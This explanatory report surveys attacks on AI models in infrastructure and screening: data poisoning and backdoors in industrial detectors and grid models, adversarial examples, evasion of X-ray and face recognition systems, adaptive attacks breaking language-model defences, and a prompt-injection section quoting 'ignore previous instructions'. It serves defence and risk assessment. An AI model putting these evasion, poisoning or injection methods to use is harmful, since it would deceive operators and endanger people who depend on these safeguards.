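The advice makes more sense against availability attacks. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much a language model's general quality fell as a growing share of its training text was corrupted. The drop in quality, Δ, followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Adding clean data lowers ε and so reduces the damage. If a were 2, the value the theory predicts for smooth cases, halving the poisoned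 share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with the model's size and how long it had trained.

### Experiments on industrial models

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) covers detectors that keep learning while in use. In a larger 2022 study of these detectors by the same three researchers and Demetrio, one falsified sensor hid six of seven attacks on a simulated water process. Many operators instead train a detector offline on archived readings.

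Ozbek and colleagues tested that arrangement in August 2026 on about 450,000 records from the SWaT water testbed. They trained 11 detectors on normal operation only, then repeated the training after adding attack records that passed as normal. The added records equalled 1% (roughly 2,800 records) to 10% of the clean training data. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives the worst score across all the kinds and amounts of contamination.

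| Detector | What it compares a new reading with | Attacks missed after clean training | F1 after clean training | Worst F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of a sequence of readings | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded the 20 nearest records are | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
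| One-class SVM | A boundary around normal operation | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | The main patterns in the whole dataset | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate the reading | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

An operator who chose a detector only by its score without poisoning would pick one of those most vulnerable to it. The more resistant detectors summarise the whole dataset, so a few bad records have little effect on them, but they miss more attacks even without poisoning. Adding clean data may not help. For example, if five attack records in the training data lie close to a planned attack, the nearest-neighbour detector will find a small distance to the fifth-nearest record, however many clean records lie elsewhere.

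Adding random noise to normal records did little harm, but Ozbek and colleagues tried only one noise level. They used one dataset and did not tune all the detectors equally. They also kept the data for setting alarm thresholds clean, whereas a real intruder might poison it too. They did not optimise the poisoned records against any detector, so a skilled attacker might do more damage with fewer records.

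Poisoned data can make a controller destabilise the process it runs, as well as stop a detector from raising an alarm. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a method in which engineers run a test on a plant, record how it responds, and compute a controller from the record without building a model of the plant. The paper proves that someone who rewrites the stored record can make every linear state feedback controller destabilise the plant.

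A plant with one variable shows the principle. Let x be the distance of a tank's level from its target, and suppose that without control x becomes 0.9x at each step. The attacker alters the record so that x seems to become −1.1x, a shift of −2. The engineers choose a control action that adds 1.1x, which would bring the level to its target in one step if the record were correct. On the real tank the result is 0.9x + 1.1x = 2x, so the error doubles at every step. Any other controller that looks stable would also fail. According to the record, it multiplies x by a number between −1 and 1, but the real number is always 2 higher, between 1 and 3, so the error grows. If the uniform shift were smaller than 2, some controllers that look stable would still be safe.

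Digge and colleagues confirmed the result on a simulated chemical reactor with four variables, even with moderate measurement noise. The attacker does not need to know the physics of the plant or how the engineers compute the controller. But the false record describes an unstable process, and in the simulation its values grew exponentially within 15 steps. A check for readings outside the instruments' physical range could expose this growth. Engineers usually build a model of the plant before designing the controller, which also gives them a chance to notice inconsistent data.

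In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) put a backdoor in a model that finds voltage faults on a power grid. They used simulated data from a standard test network with 123 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. When the trigger was present, the model classified faults as normal operation. They poisoned 10% to 40% of the training data and reported that the attack succeeded even at 10%. On clean data the model's accuracy was 0.84, against 0.87 without the backdoor, a difference an operator would be unlikely to notice without a clean version for comparison.

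These experiments assume very different kinds of access:

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Continually learning water detectors (2022) | One sensor's readings during retraining | Everything about the detector |
| Ozbek and colleagues | Additional records in the training archive | The measurements used and the general method |
| Digge and colleagues | The whole stored record of a plant test | The contents of the record, but not the plant's physics or the design method |
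| Jean and Kuniyilh | At least 10% of the training data, part of the training process, and some live readings | Part of the model's design |

The grid backdoor requires the most access. An outsider would struggle to get it, though a dishonest employee at the supplier might already have most of it. The contaminated archive is the most realistic case, since a filing error could produce it. Rewriting a test record takes access to only one file, but few plants are likely to compute controllers straight from such a file. Researchers ran all four experiments on testbed data or simulations, so none measured how a poisoned model would affect a plant in service.

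### Proving where data came from

Signatures reveal changes made to data after it was signed, but not errors it already contained. If engineers signed a plant-test record as soon as the test ended, the signature would reveal any later rewriting. Signing an archive that already included attack readings would not reveal them.

Hashes also counter the expired-domain attack. NSA and its partners advise dataset compilers to publish a hash of each item, so that users can discard any download that no longer matches its hash. Harmless changes, such as resizing an image, also alter the hash, so users following this advice would discard some usable items too. For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to examine them.

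Text collected by a web crawler is harder to protect because there is no approved original to compare it with. For instance, the agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. That makes poisoning harder for an attacker who owns a few domains. It would probably help less against the mass commenting that Graf and colleagues describe, because the attacker posts the same message on a great many sites. NSA and its partners say that organisations without the resources to vet crawled data should not use it for now. A utility that buys a language model in effect lets the developer decide whether to use such data.

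Good provenance records are also useful after an attack. If investigators find that someone tampered with a flow meter from March to June, the operator can look up which training sets included the readings from those months and which models were trained on them. The operator can then remove those readings and retrain the models instead of discarding the whole archive.

### Finding poison in the data

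NSA and its partners recommend screening for unusual records, which catches crude poison such as impossible pressure readings. Clean-label poisons are harder to catch because they are designed to look ordinary. Han and colleagues cite an evaluation of five screening criteria in which none reliably separated clean data from poisoned data, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack.

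Screening can also remove a lot of good data. In one test, Han and colleagues hid 500 poisoned images among 50,000. One outlier-based method discarded about 20,000 images but found only about 60 of the poisoned ones. At a plant, the unusual records include data from storms, start-ups and real failures, which are the events a model most needs to learn about.

Han and colleagues propose starting from a few examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. Their method, SAGE, uses a neural network trained on separate images to measure how similar two pictures are. It then estimates the probability that a picture is poisoned:

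g = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified example j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight wⱼ rises steeply with the picture's similarity to that example. SAGE removes the picture if g is at least 0.5. The main tests used only 22 verified examples, 20 clean and two poisoned. A picture equally similar to all of them would have a g of 2/22, or about 0.09, so SAGE removes only pictures that closely resemble a known poisoned example.

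Against targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average, after which the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE discarded no more than 2% of the training data, although between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. It was less effective against backdoors, reducing their success rate from about 90–94% to 13–46%. On a harder image set, it found only about half the poisoned images.

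The method needs at least one confirmed poison, so it is more useful to an operator that has already found part of an attack than to a utility checking whether its archive is clean. A version for pump data would also need a similarity measure trained on other plants' readings, and nobody has shown that this would work. Han and colleagues recognise that an attacker who knew about SAGE could try to make the remaining poisons look less like the ones already found.

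### Scanning the finished model

If poison gets past these checks, an operator can look for a backdoor in the model itself. Most scanners assume that the trigger never varies, but some recent attacks vary it. Jean and Kuniyilh used a second neural network to generate a different trigger for each input, and Hu and colleagues used file paths that look like ordinary text as triggers. Hu and colleagues' backdoor responded as often to paths that were not in the poisoned data as to paths that were, so a scanner that checked for a list of known triggers would miss it.

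Operators who buy training data should test a model trained on that data combined with the plant's own records, because poisoning may not show up in a model trained on the purchased data alone. Clarke and colleagues found that 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect when a language model was trained only on them, but the same examples produced a backdoor that worked 72% of the time after the team added 100,000 clean ones.

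Nobody can guarantee clean data, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to restrict and check an agent's actions. This approach does not depend on finding the trigger.

### Voting among models that share no data

NSA and its partners also recommend an ensemble, a group of distinct models that vote on each answer, because poison may affect only some of them. The 2022 water study offers some support, since poison made for one detector did not fully carry over to a detector with a different design. But if every model learns from the same archive, poison could still affect them all.

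An ensemble gives a guarantee only when its members train on separate data. Suppose an operator uses a fixed rule to assign each record to exactly one of 100 groups, then trains one model on each group. Each poisoned record that an attacker adds can then influence at most one model, and so change at most one vote.

If the clean models vote 70 to 30 that a pump is failing, k poisoned records can at worst turn the vote into 70 − k against 30 + k. With 20 poisoned records the vote is 50 to 50, and if ties keep the original answer, the result is still "failing". It takes 21 to reverse it. In general, with n₁ votes for the winning answer and n₂ for the runner-up, the number of poisoned records that cannot change the result is:

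r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. In practice, the operator has to fix the tie rule in advance, without knowing which answer is the original. If ties always count as "failing", a 70 to 30 vote for "healthy" withstands only 19 poisoned records. Even when the guarantee holds, the original answer may be wrong.

If the 100 models all train on the same data, the calculation fails at the first step, because a single poisoned record could change all 100 votes, even if the models have different designs. The same problem arises if every model starts from the same pre-trained model, or if an attacker can influence a shared program that prepares the data for all of them.

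Twenty records is a small number for a plant, where a sensor that takes a reading every second produces 3,600 an hour. If the operator assigned these readings to groups at random, one hour of tampering would reach nearly every model. The operator should keep related records together, for example by putting all the data from one site in the same group. The formula then counts poisoned groups instead of poisoned records. Separate training also leaves each model with little data. An operator with records of 200 pump failures would have only two for each of its 100 models.

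A vendor with many customers is in a much better position. If it serves 400 utilities, it can divide them into 100 groups of four and train one model on each group's data. An attacker who breaks into one utility's historian can then change at most one model's vote, however much of the data they alter. If 70 models vote that a pump is failing and 30 that it is healthy, with ties counting as "failing", the attacker must poison data from at least 21 groups to change the result to "healthy".

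## Can a model be made to withstand adversarial inputs?

Clean training data does not protect a model against adversarial examples, because the attacker alters the model's inputs after training. Developers can make a model withstand small input changes of a kind they choose in advance, though this usually makes it less accurate. Nobody has yet built a model that withstands everything a traveller might pack in a suitcase or hold in front of a camera.

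### Why a small change can have a large effect

Suppose a model at the water plant multiplies each of 100 sensor readings by 0.1, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total is above 1. If the total is 1.3, an attacker who lowers every reading by 0.05 reduces it by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, to 0.8. The model then raises no alarm, although each reading has changed only slightly.

Random errors of the same size do far less damage. If each reading is wrong by 0.05, up or down at random, most of the errors cancel and the total typically moves by only about 0.05 (0.1 × 0.05 × √100). The attacker's change is ten times as effective because every part of it moves the total in the same direction. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, which would make the advantage nearly 400-fold. A model that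 copes well with a grainy camera can therefore still fail on an image that looks perfect to a person.

By the same arithmetic, an attacker who controls fewer inputs has to change each one more. With only five of the 100 sensors, the attacker would have to move each reading by 1.0 instead of 0.05 to shift the total by 0.5. Inside a plant, those readings also have to agree with those from the other sensors.

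Close to any particular input, a neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so an attacker only has to find the weights of that sum.

### How attackers search for the change

For an input x with the correct answer y, an attacker who knows the model looks for the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible within a limit ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change. Researchers usually measure it by the largest change to any single number (written ℓ∞) or by the square root of the sum of the squared changes (ℓ2). The attack on the 100 sensors has an ℓ∞ size of 0.05 and an ℓ2 size of √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5.

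A developer trains a model by calculating how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The attacker does the same calculation for the input. The resulting gradient shows, for each pixel or reading, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The simplest attack moves every number by ε in the harmful direction:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

For a weighted sum, this is the worst possible change. A neural network's gradient varies from point to point, so a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. It recalculates the gradient after each step and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the limit. Vassilev and colleagues also describe universal changes, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to almost any image.

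Attacks developed on a substitute model often also work on a target model whose internals the attacker cannot see, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories.

An attacker can also work from the target's replies alone. If the system returns a score, the attacker can make small changes to an input and estimate the gradient from how the score changes. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the input they want misclassified, keeping only the steps that preserve the error. An operator can hinder both methods by withholding scores and limiting queries, but neither measure stops an attack that transfers from a substitute model.

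### Training on attacked inputs

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers to the attacked inputs. The aim is to find the parameters θ that solve:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The maximization inside the brackets is the attacker's task, and the minimization outside is ordinary training. In practice, the developer takes a batch of images, uses several gradient steps to find a damaging change to each, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed images. If the attack uses ten gradient steps, each round of training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

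The public leaderboard *RobustBench* tests adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench rankings with ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28% when the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range.

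The attack therefore defeats the leading model on about one in five of the images that it would otherwise classify correctly. This is one of the "toy" problems that Rando and colleagues call unsolved. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model in first place, so the exact leader is uncertain. The averages are much lower:

| Images and limit on the change | Models | Average accuracy without attack | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost through robust training |
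|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 size of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (larger photographs), 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related design. Only two of the 186 were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 of a point.

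These results weaken the case for using a robust model. Raff and colleagues assumed in their formula that a robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others, but the leaderboard shows that it is less accurate on them. In the earlier example, the model was 95% accurate and 1% of inputs were under attack. If the robust model gets only 75% of attacked inputs right, the loss of accuracy worth accepting falls from 0.95 of a percentage point to about 0.76. The average losses in the table are several times that, so a robust model is justified only in the high-harm cases that Raff and colleagues allowed for.

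Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change that the developer trained on. *X-Adv* (2023) describes simulated attacks on software that detects knives in baggage X-rays, where the attacker adds small metal objects to the bag. The researchers scored detectors out of 100 by mean average precision, which accounts for both missed items and false detections. The attack cut an ordinary detector's score from 72 to 19. Training the detector against pixel noise gave it little protection, but training it against the metal objects raised its score under attack to 53, and it still scored 73 on ordinary scans.

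The team also pasted random blue and orange patches, the colours in which X-ray software displays metal and organic material, into the training images of another detector. Its score under attack rose from 23 to 47, with almost no loss on ordinary scans. Not every defence, therefore, reduces accuracy as much as the one Bunzel measured. A developer who knows roughly what attackers will do can get some protection while losing little accuracy, but 53 is still far below 73.

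### A guarantee for small changes

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to an input within a stated size can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, can provide such a proof even for large image models.

Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 size below R can then alter the answer, where:

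R = (s/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB))

Here z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two z values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The guarantee works because a small shift in the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies. Most copies of the altered input could just as well have come from the original, so if the model assigns a large majority of the original's copies to one class, that class cannot drop to a minority.

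In practice, the software has to estimate the probabilities from a sample. It uses cautious estimates, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

In the water-plant example, with noise of 0.5 on each reading, the alarm's total of 1.3 stays above the threshold in about 73% of the noisy copies. This gives R = 0.3, which is less than the attack's size of 0.5, so the certificate correctly does not cover the attack. If the total had been 1.64, pA would have been 0.9 and R about 0.64. The same attack would have lowered the total only to 1.14, and the alarm would still have sounded.

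With an R of 0.64, the model's answer is guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker shifts all 100 sensor readings by up to 0.064 each, or a single reading by up to 0.64. If one unit is a sensor's normal variation, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who falsifies a single reading by that much.

The guarantee covers even less for a camera. A 224 by 224 colour image contains 150,000 numbers, each scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over them, the certified radius of 0.64 allows each number to change by less than half of one brightness step out of 256. Turning a single pixel from black to white has an ℓ2 size of 1.73, which already exceeds the radius. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 has a size of about 17, or 27 times the radius.

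Physical attacks usually involve these larger changes. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) explains that they tend to be less constrained and more conspicuous than digital attacks because they must work as the light, angle and distance change. Moving the camera slightly can also change far more pixels than the certificate allows. As with the voting models, the certificate does not show that the original answer was right.

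More noise gives a larger radius but makes the input harder to classify. Some newer systems reduce this problem by using a model to remove the noise from each copy before an ordinary classifier classifies it. Running a model a thousand times per input is also slow. That may be acceptable for a daily pump assessment, but hardly for a controller that acts many times a second.

Formal verification needs no random sampling, but it takes a lot of computation on large networks. It may therefore suit a small sensor model better than a camera system, provided someone can state in advance which input changes matter.

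### Why detectors look better than they are

A vendor may add a second model to reject inputs that show signs of tampering, instead of making the original model robust. Such a detector can score very well on known attacks, because each attack method leaves characteristic traces that a classifier can learn. But an adaptive attacker searches for a change that leaves fewer traces. If D(x) is the detector's score for how suspicious an input is, the attacker now maximises L(f(x + δ), y) − λD(x + δ), where λ sets the weight given to avoiding detection.

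In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods in this way. A 2018 evaluation found a related fault in defences that blocked ordinary attacks by obscuring the gradients those attacks follow. The researchers replaced the obstructing step with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient, and the attacks worked again. The defences had made adversarial examples harder to find by one method but had not removed them.

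In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences using adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Earlier reports had put attack success near zero for most of these defences.

A detector for adversarial inputs can do badly even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. *X-Adv* trained a detector on X-ray images altered by an older attack, then tested it on a new attack of its own. The detector classified 57% to 63% of the images correctly on one dataset and 75% to 77% on another. Some of this was a calibration problem, because the detector ranked most altered images as more suspicious than clean ones. An operator could have set a better alarm threshold, but only with examples of the new attack.

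### Baggage X-rays

The same team tested their attack on real luggage. They collected 80 scans using a commercial scanner of a type common in stations and airports, 16 small 3D-printed iron objects, and belongings borrowed from staff and students. They shaped the objects using a detector design called DOAM, then tested them on a separately trained copy of DOAM and on a detector with a different design.

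| Position of the metal objects | Score, DOAM | Score, different design |
|---|---|---|
| No objects in the bag | 91 | 95 |
| Best position the attack could find | 33 | 25 |
| Slightly moved or turned | 51 | 57 |
| Random | 76 | 76 |

A smuggler packs the bag and can choose the position, but the contents may move on the way to the scanner, so the third row is probably closer to real use than the second. Results also varied by item. With the objects in the best position, DOAM's score fell from 83 to 3 for utility knives, but only from 84 to 66 for scissors.

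The researchers had no access to the scanner's own detection software, which is a trade secret, so these figures apply to research detectors. The experiment is almost four years old but remains a standard reference. *CRaFT-XDet*, a November 2026 paper on X-ray detection, still cites it. An airport that wants to know how its current system would perform has to ask the supplier to run a similar test.

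The results suggest that running two detectors on the same image would add less protection than a buyer might hope, because the detectors' errors were not independent. The iron objects fooled a detector with a different design about as well as the one they were made for. If two detectors each missed 20% of attacks, only 4% would get past both if the errors were independent, but more would if the same attacks tended to fool both.

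A second sensor that measures something else should help more, because the attacker then has to fool both with the same object. For example, the attack in *X-Adv* assumed a fixed view from above, and a side view would show the objects in a different shape. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which models that combine several types of data resisted some attacks, but they also cite others in which attackers fooled all the types at once.

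Human screeners are a stronger check because the iron objects do not hide a knife from a person. The researchers who designed the attack say a real smuggler would still struggle to get past security because people help inspect the luggage, and they urged the airport they contacted to keep its human inspectors.

The protection that human screeners provide depends on which images they see. *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a trade article that draws on manufacturers, describes AI as the first filter, clearing most bags automatically and passing only a fraction to staff. Suppose screeners spot 80% of the knives in the images they see. If screeners check every bag, a smuggler who has completely fooled the detector still gets caught 80% of the time. If screeners check only a random 5% of the bags the AI has cleared, that falls to 4%.

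### Faces at the border

A face recognition system turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and calculates how similar two templates are. A passport gate compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph and opens if the similarity is above a threshold. Operators choose that threshold by its false match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. NIST's benchmark for one-to-one checks uses a rate of one in a million.

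A strict threshold guards well against accidental matches but may not stop deliberate ones. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) attacked Amazon's Rekognition service at a confidence threshold of 99, the minimum that Amazon recommends for law enforcement. They submitted 100 face images per target and used the returned scores to estimate the target's template, much as a surveyor locates a point from its distances to known landmarks. They then generated a face to fit the estimate. On a standard set of photographs, Rekognition accepted this face as the target 92.8% of the time. On open-source systems with a false match rate of one in a million, the attack succeeded 33% to 89% of the time.

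This is a serious problem for an online identity check that returns scores. A passport gate is harder to attack, because a traveller normally learns only whether it opened. The traveller also has to present a face to a camera, whereas Kim and colleagues submitted image files.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, tested a physical method on five recognition models. They used a sheet of glass to reflect a second person's face over the first person's in the camera's view. At a false match rate of 1%, the models accepted between 0.04% and 13.67% of video frames as somebody else. At 5%, they accepted between 0.55% and 32.75%.

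These conditions favoured the attacker. The thresholds were 10,000 to 50,000 times looser than a one-in-a-million threshold, and the faces were photographs on a laptop screen, not live people. In the two models with the highest rates at the 5% setting, most of the false matches were to a third person whose face was not involved, which would be of little use to someone carrying a particular passport. The highest rate of matches to the reflected face was 9.3%.

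Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that software that checks for a live person accepted roughly 80% to 96% of the frames attacked with the reflection. But the same software had accepted 90% to 95% of the unaltered faces, which were also on a screen and should have been rejected. The result is therefore more evidence that the checks were poor than that the attack was good. The experiment did not include a camera that measures depth directly, which would be the obvious second sensor for a gate.

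An impostor has a better chance of being accepted when the camera takes repeated pictures. One of the newer models accepted only 7.26% of frames at the 1% setting, but it accepted at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos. A gate that opens on any single match gives an attacker many attempts in a few seconds. Requiring several matches in a row reduces the number of attempts.

Other attacks have not carried over well to new systems or real conditions. A "master face" is a single face built to match many different people. According to *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026), follow-up studies found that earlier master faces worked only on outdated systems. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes similar difficulties with adversarial make-up, and notes that other physical methods often need special equipment or tailoring to one person. The patch in *Real-World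 Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) fooled a recognition model that was not used to design it, but it was tested on only ten people, under controlled indoor conditions. The paper accepts that a human observer would probably notice the patch.

An officer beside the gate would therefore add a lot of protection against patches and sheets of glass. The officer may do less well against ordinary disguises, which fraudsters are known to have used. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me, an online identity service, in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of others. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded. US prosecutors say a New Jersey man later used wigs to help get fake driving licences past the same service.

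### Surveillance video

The evidence on surveillance cameras is thinner. Researchers have fooled video classifiers by altering every frame or only a few, but these attacks change the recording. An intruder who could do that to a live feed could also replace it with old footage, so preventing either is a matter for network security.

An attacker who can only walk past the camera has a harder task, because the attack must work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and fool a detector that examines many overlapping parts of each picture. *ColorFD* (2026), which deals with aerial and satellite images, observes that researchers evaluate most physical attacks digitally, without enough testing in real surroundings. High success rates from such studies are a poor guide to what would happen at a station or a border fence.

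Repeated pictures help the defender because a person avoiding detection has to stay hidden in every frame. Suppose a patterned coat hides its wearer in 90% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden for 50 frames would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the real chance would be higher, but a second camera at a different angle would reduce it. A thermal camera could also help, since a pattern printed to confuse an ordinary camera may not show up in a thermal image.

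### Prompt injection

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully stop prompt injection attacks on language-model assistants and agents. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because developers can make a database keep commands and data strictly apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

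Developers can still make prompt injection harder by marking outside text as data. Training the model to resist injections also helps but is not enough by itself, according to a Center for Internet Security report covered in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even weaker, since an attacker can reword them.

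David C therefore recommends limiting what a manipulated model can do. When a model processes text from an outsider, its privileges should drop to that outsider's level. An assistant reading a contractor's report, for example, could not cancel a work order unless the contractor could. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit, because the model may be following the attacker's instructions. Operators should also log failed attempts to use tools, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining a prompt injection. If an operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

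Later official advice on agents is consistent with this. At the end of April 2026, agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand told organisations to introduce agents gradually, monitor them closely and keep people in charge, as Edwards reports in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (2026).

At an October event covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop when agencies use AI agents. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies have enough staff to involve a person at every step, and preferred to restrict what the agents can do and monitor them continuously.

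## How likely are these attacks on working infrastructure?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a poisoning or adversarial-example attack on an AI model at a working plant. In the best-documented intrusions of 2025 and 2026, the attackers relied on weak passwords and exposed equipment and did not need to deceive a model. Laboratory studies show that an intruder who already has access could deceive one. A subtle attack of this kind might never be recognised, so the lack of confirmed cases is not strong evidence that none have occurred.

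### What an attacker needs

The difficulty of an attack depends on where the model gets its inputs. A traveller chooses what goes into a suitcase, and a contractor can send a report to a utility's office assistant, so neither has to break into a system. Deceiving a model that reads a plant's sensors is much harder.

An attacker needs access to either the readings sent to the model or the records it is trained on. They also need to know how the process behaves, because false readings have to be consistent with the rest of the plant's data.

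This last requirement defeats some obvious tricks. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina et al., 2019) tested an attacker who hides sabotage by replaying readings from a normal day. Unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, the replay caused more alarms, because the old values disagreed with the ones the attacker could not change. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin et al., 2019) reports that freezing a single sensor at its last normal value fails for the same reason.

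### Evading detectors when the readings must make sense

Both teams found that a better-informed attacker needs to falsify only a few sensors. Erba and colleagues used data from WADI, a water distribution testbed in Singapore with 82 monitored sensors. Their anomaly detector flagged 68% of the readings taken during attacks on the physical process. The share fell to 12% when the attacker also falsified four sensors.

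One version of the attacker knew only that the operator used a neural network, and learned what normal operation looked like by watching the plant's network traffic. The attacker's false readings also worked against detectors of two other designs. Tests on a physical testbed then showed that an attacker could produce such readings fast enough for a live attack.

Even after the drop to 12%, the detector raised the alarm about twelve times as often during a concealed attack as during normal operation, when it wrongly flagged about 1% of readings. An attack lasting several hours would probably leave some trace, although staff who see false alarms every day might dismiss it.

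Zizzo and colleagues studied a detector that predicts each reading in the SWaT water treatment testbed from earlier ones. To hide an attack, the attacker had to falsify 2.87 of 12 sensors on average, or 3.74 of 26 when the detector also monitored equipment with on and off states. Falsifying one flow sensor was enough to hide one of the attacks. The attacker knew everything about the detector and had an accurate model of the plant's physics, which few outsiders would have.

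In both studies, the attacker could also send the detector different readings from those the controllers used. In earlier work cited by Zizzo and colleagues, the same false data had to both fool the detector and carry out the physical attack, and the researchers found no effective attack, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future behaviour. An operator can therefore make evasion harder by feeding its detector the same data that its controllers act on, though this would not help if the attacker had taken over a controller.

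A more recent experiment changed the timing of readings but not their values. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) trained an AI adversary to delay control messages so that valves worked harder than necessary and liquids mixed less accurately. They trained it in simulation to avoid damage, then tested it on a small mixing plant with three tanks and a Siemens industrial controller. Five neural-network detectors monitored the process.

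| Attack | What the adversary knew about the detectors | Share of attack samples the detectors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random delays | Nothing | 84–99% |
| Slow, trained attack | Nothing | 69–70% |
| Slow, trained attack | Some details | 28–37% |
| Slow, trained attack | Everything | 0.1% or less |

The second row makes the detectors look better than they are, because about half of their alarms in that test were false. The results also show how much an intruder gains from knowing how the detector works. Keeping the detector's design and settings confidential therefore gives an operator some protection, but the operator should not rely on secrecy alone.

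The physical damage was modest. In the tuning runs, the team's chosen version of the attack made the equipment cycle 7.9% more often and cut the plant's output by 4.1%. A ten-year valve would last about 9.3 years if its life depends only on the number of cycles. Inaccurate mixing could matter more, for instance when making medicine. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to transfer best to batch processes such as blending and dosing. It would be harder to use on fast machinery and safety systems, where a delay of milliseconds may be noticeable. They did not test detectors that check readings against physical laws.

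### Why attack the model at all?

The attackers in these three studies are already inside the plant's network or control its data. Someone who can falsify or delay messages between controllers and pumps may well be able to stop the pumps. For an attacker who wants to cut off a town's water immediately, deceiving the anomaly detector adds work and gains almost nothing, because staff will notice the outage anyway. This is the strongest reason to expect attacks that deceive detectors to be rare.

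Evading detection helps an intruder more when the damage builds up slowly. Suppose an intruder wears out a machine a little each day, and staff stop the attack on the day the detector flags it. If the detector has a 50% chance of flagging it each day, the attack lasts two days on average. If the intruder cuts that chance to 2%, the attack lasts 50 days on average and does 25 times as much damage. An intruder who can wreck the machine in an hour gains nothing from lowering that chance.

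Erba and colleagues point to Stuxnet as a precedent for such attacks, although it did not involve machine learning. This malicious software changed the speed of nuclear centrifuges while sending false readings to hide the change. Whoever built it had the resources of a state and wanted to cause slow damage that looked accidental. An attacker with the same aim today would have to get past any AI detector the plant used.

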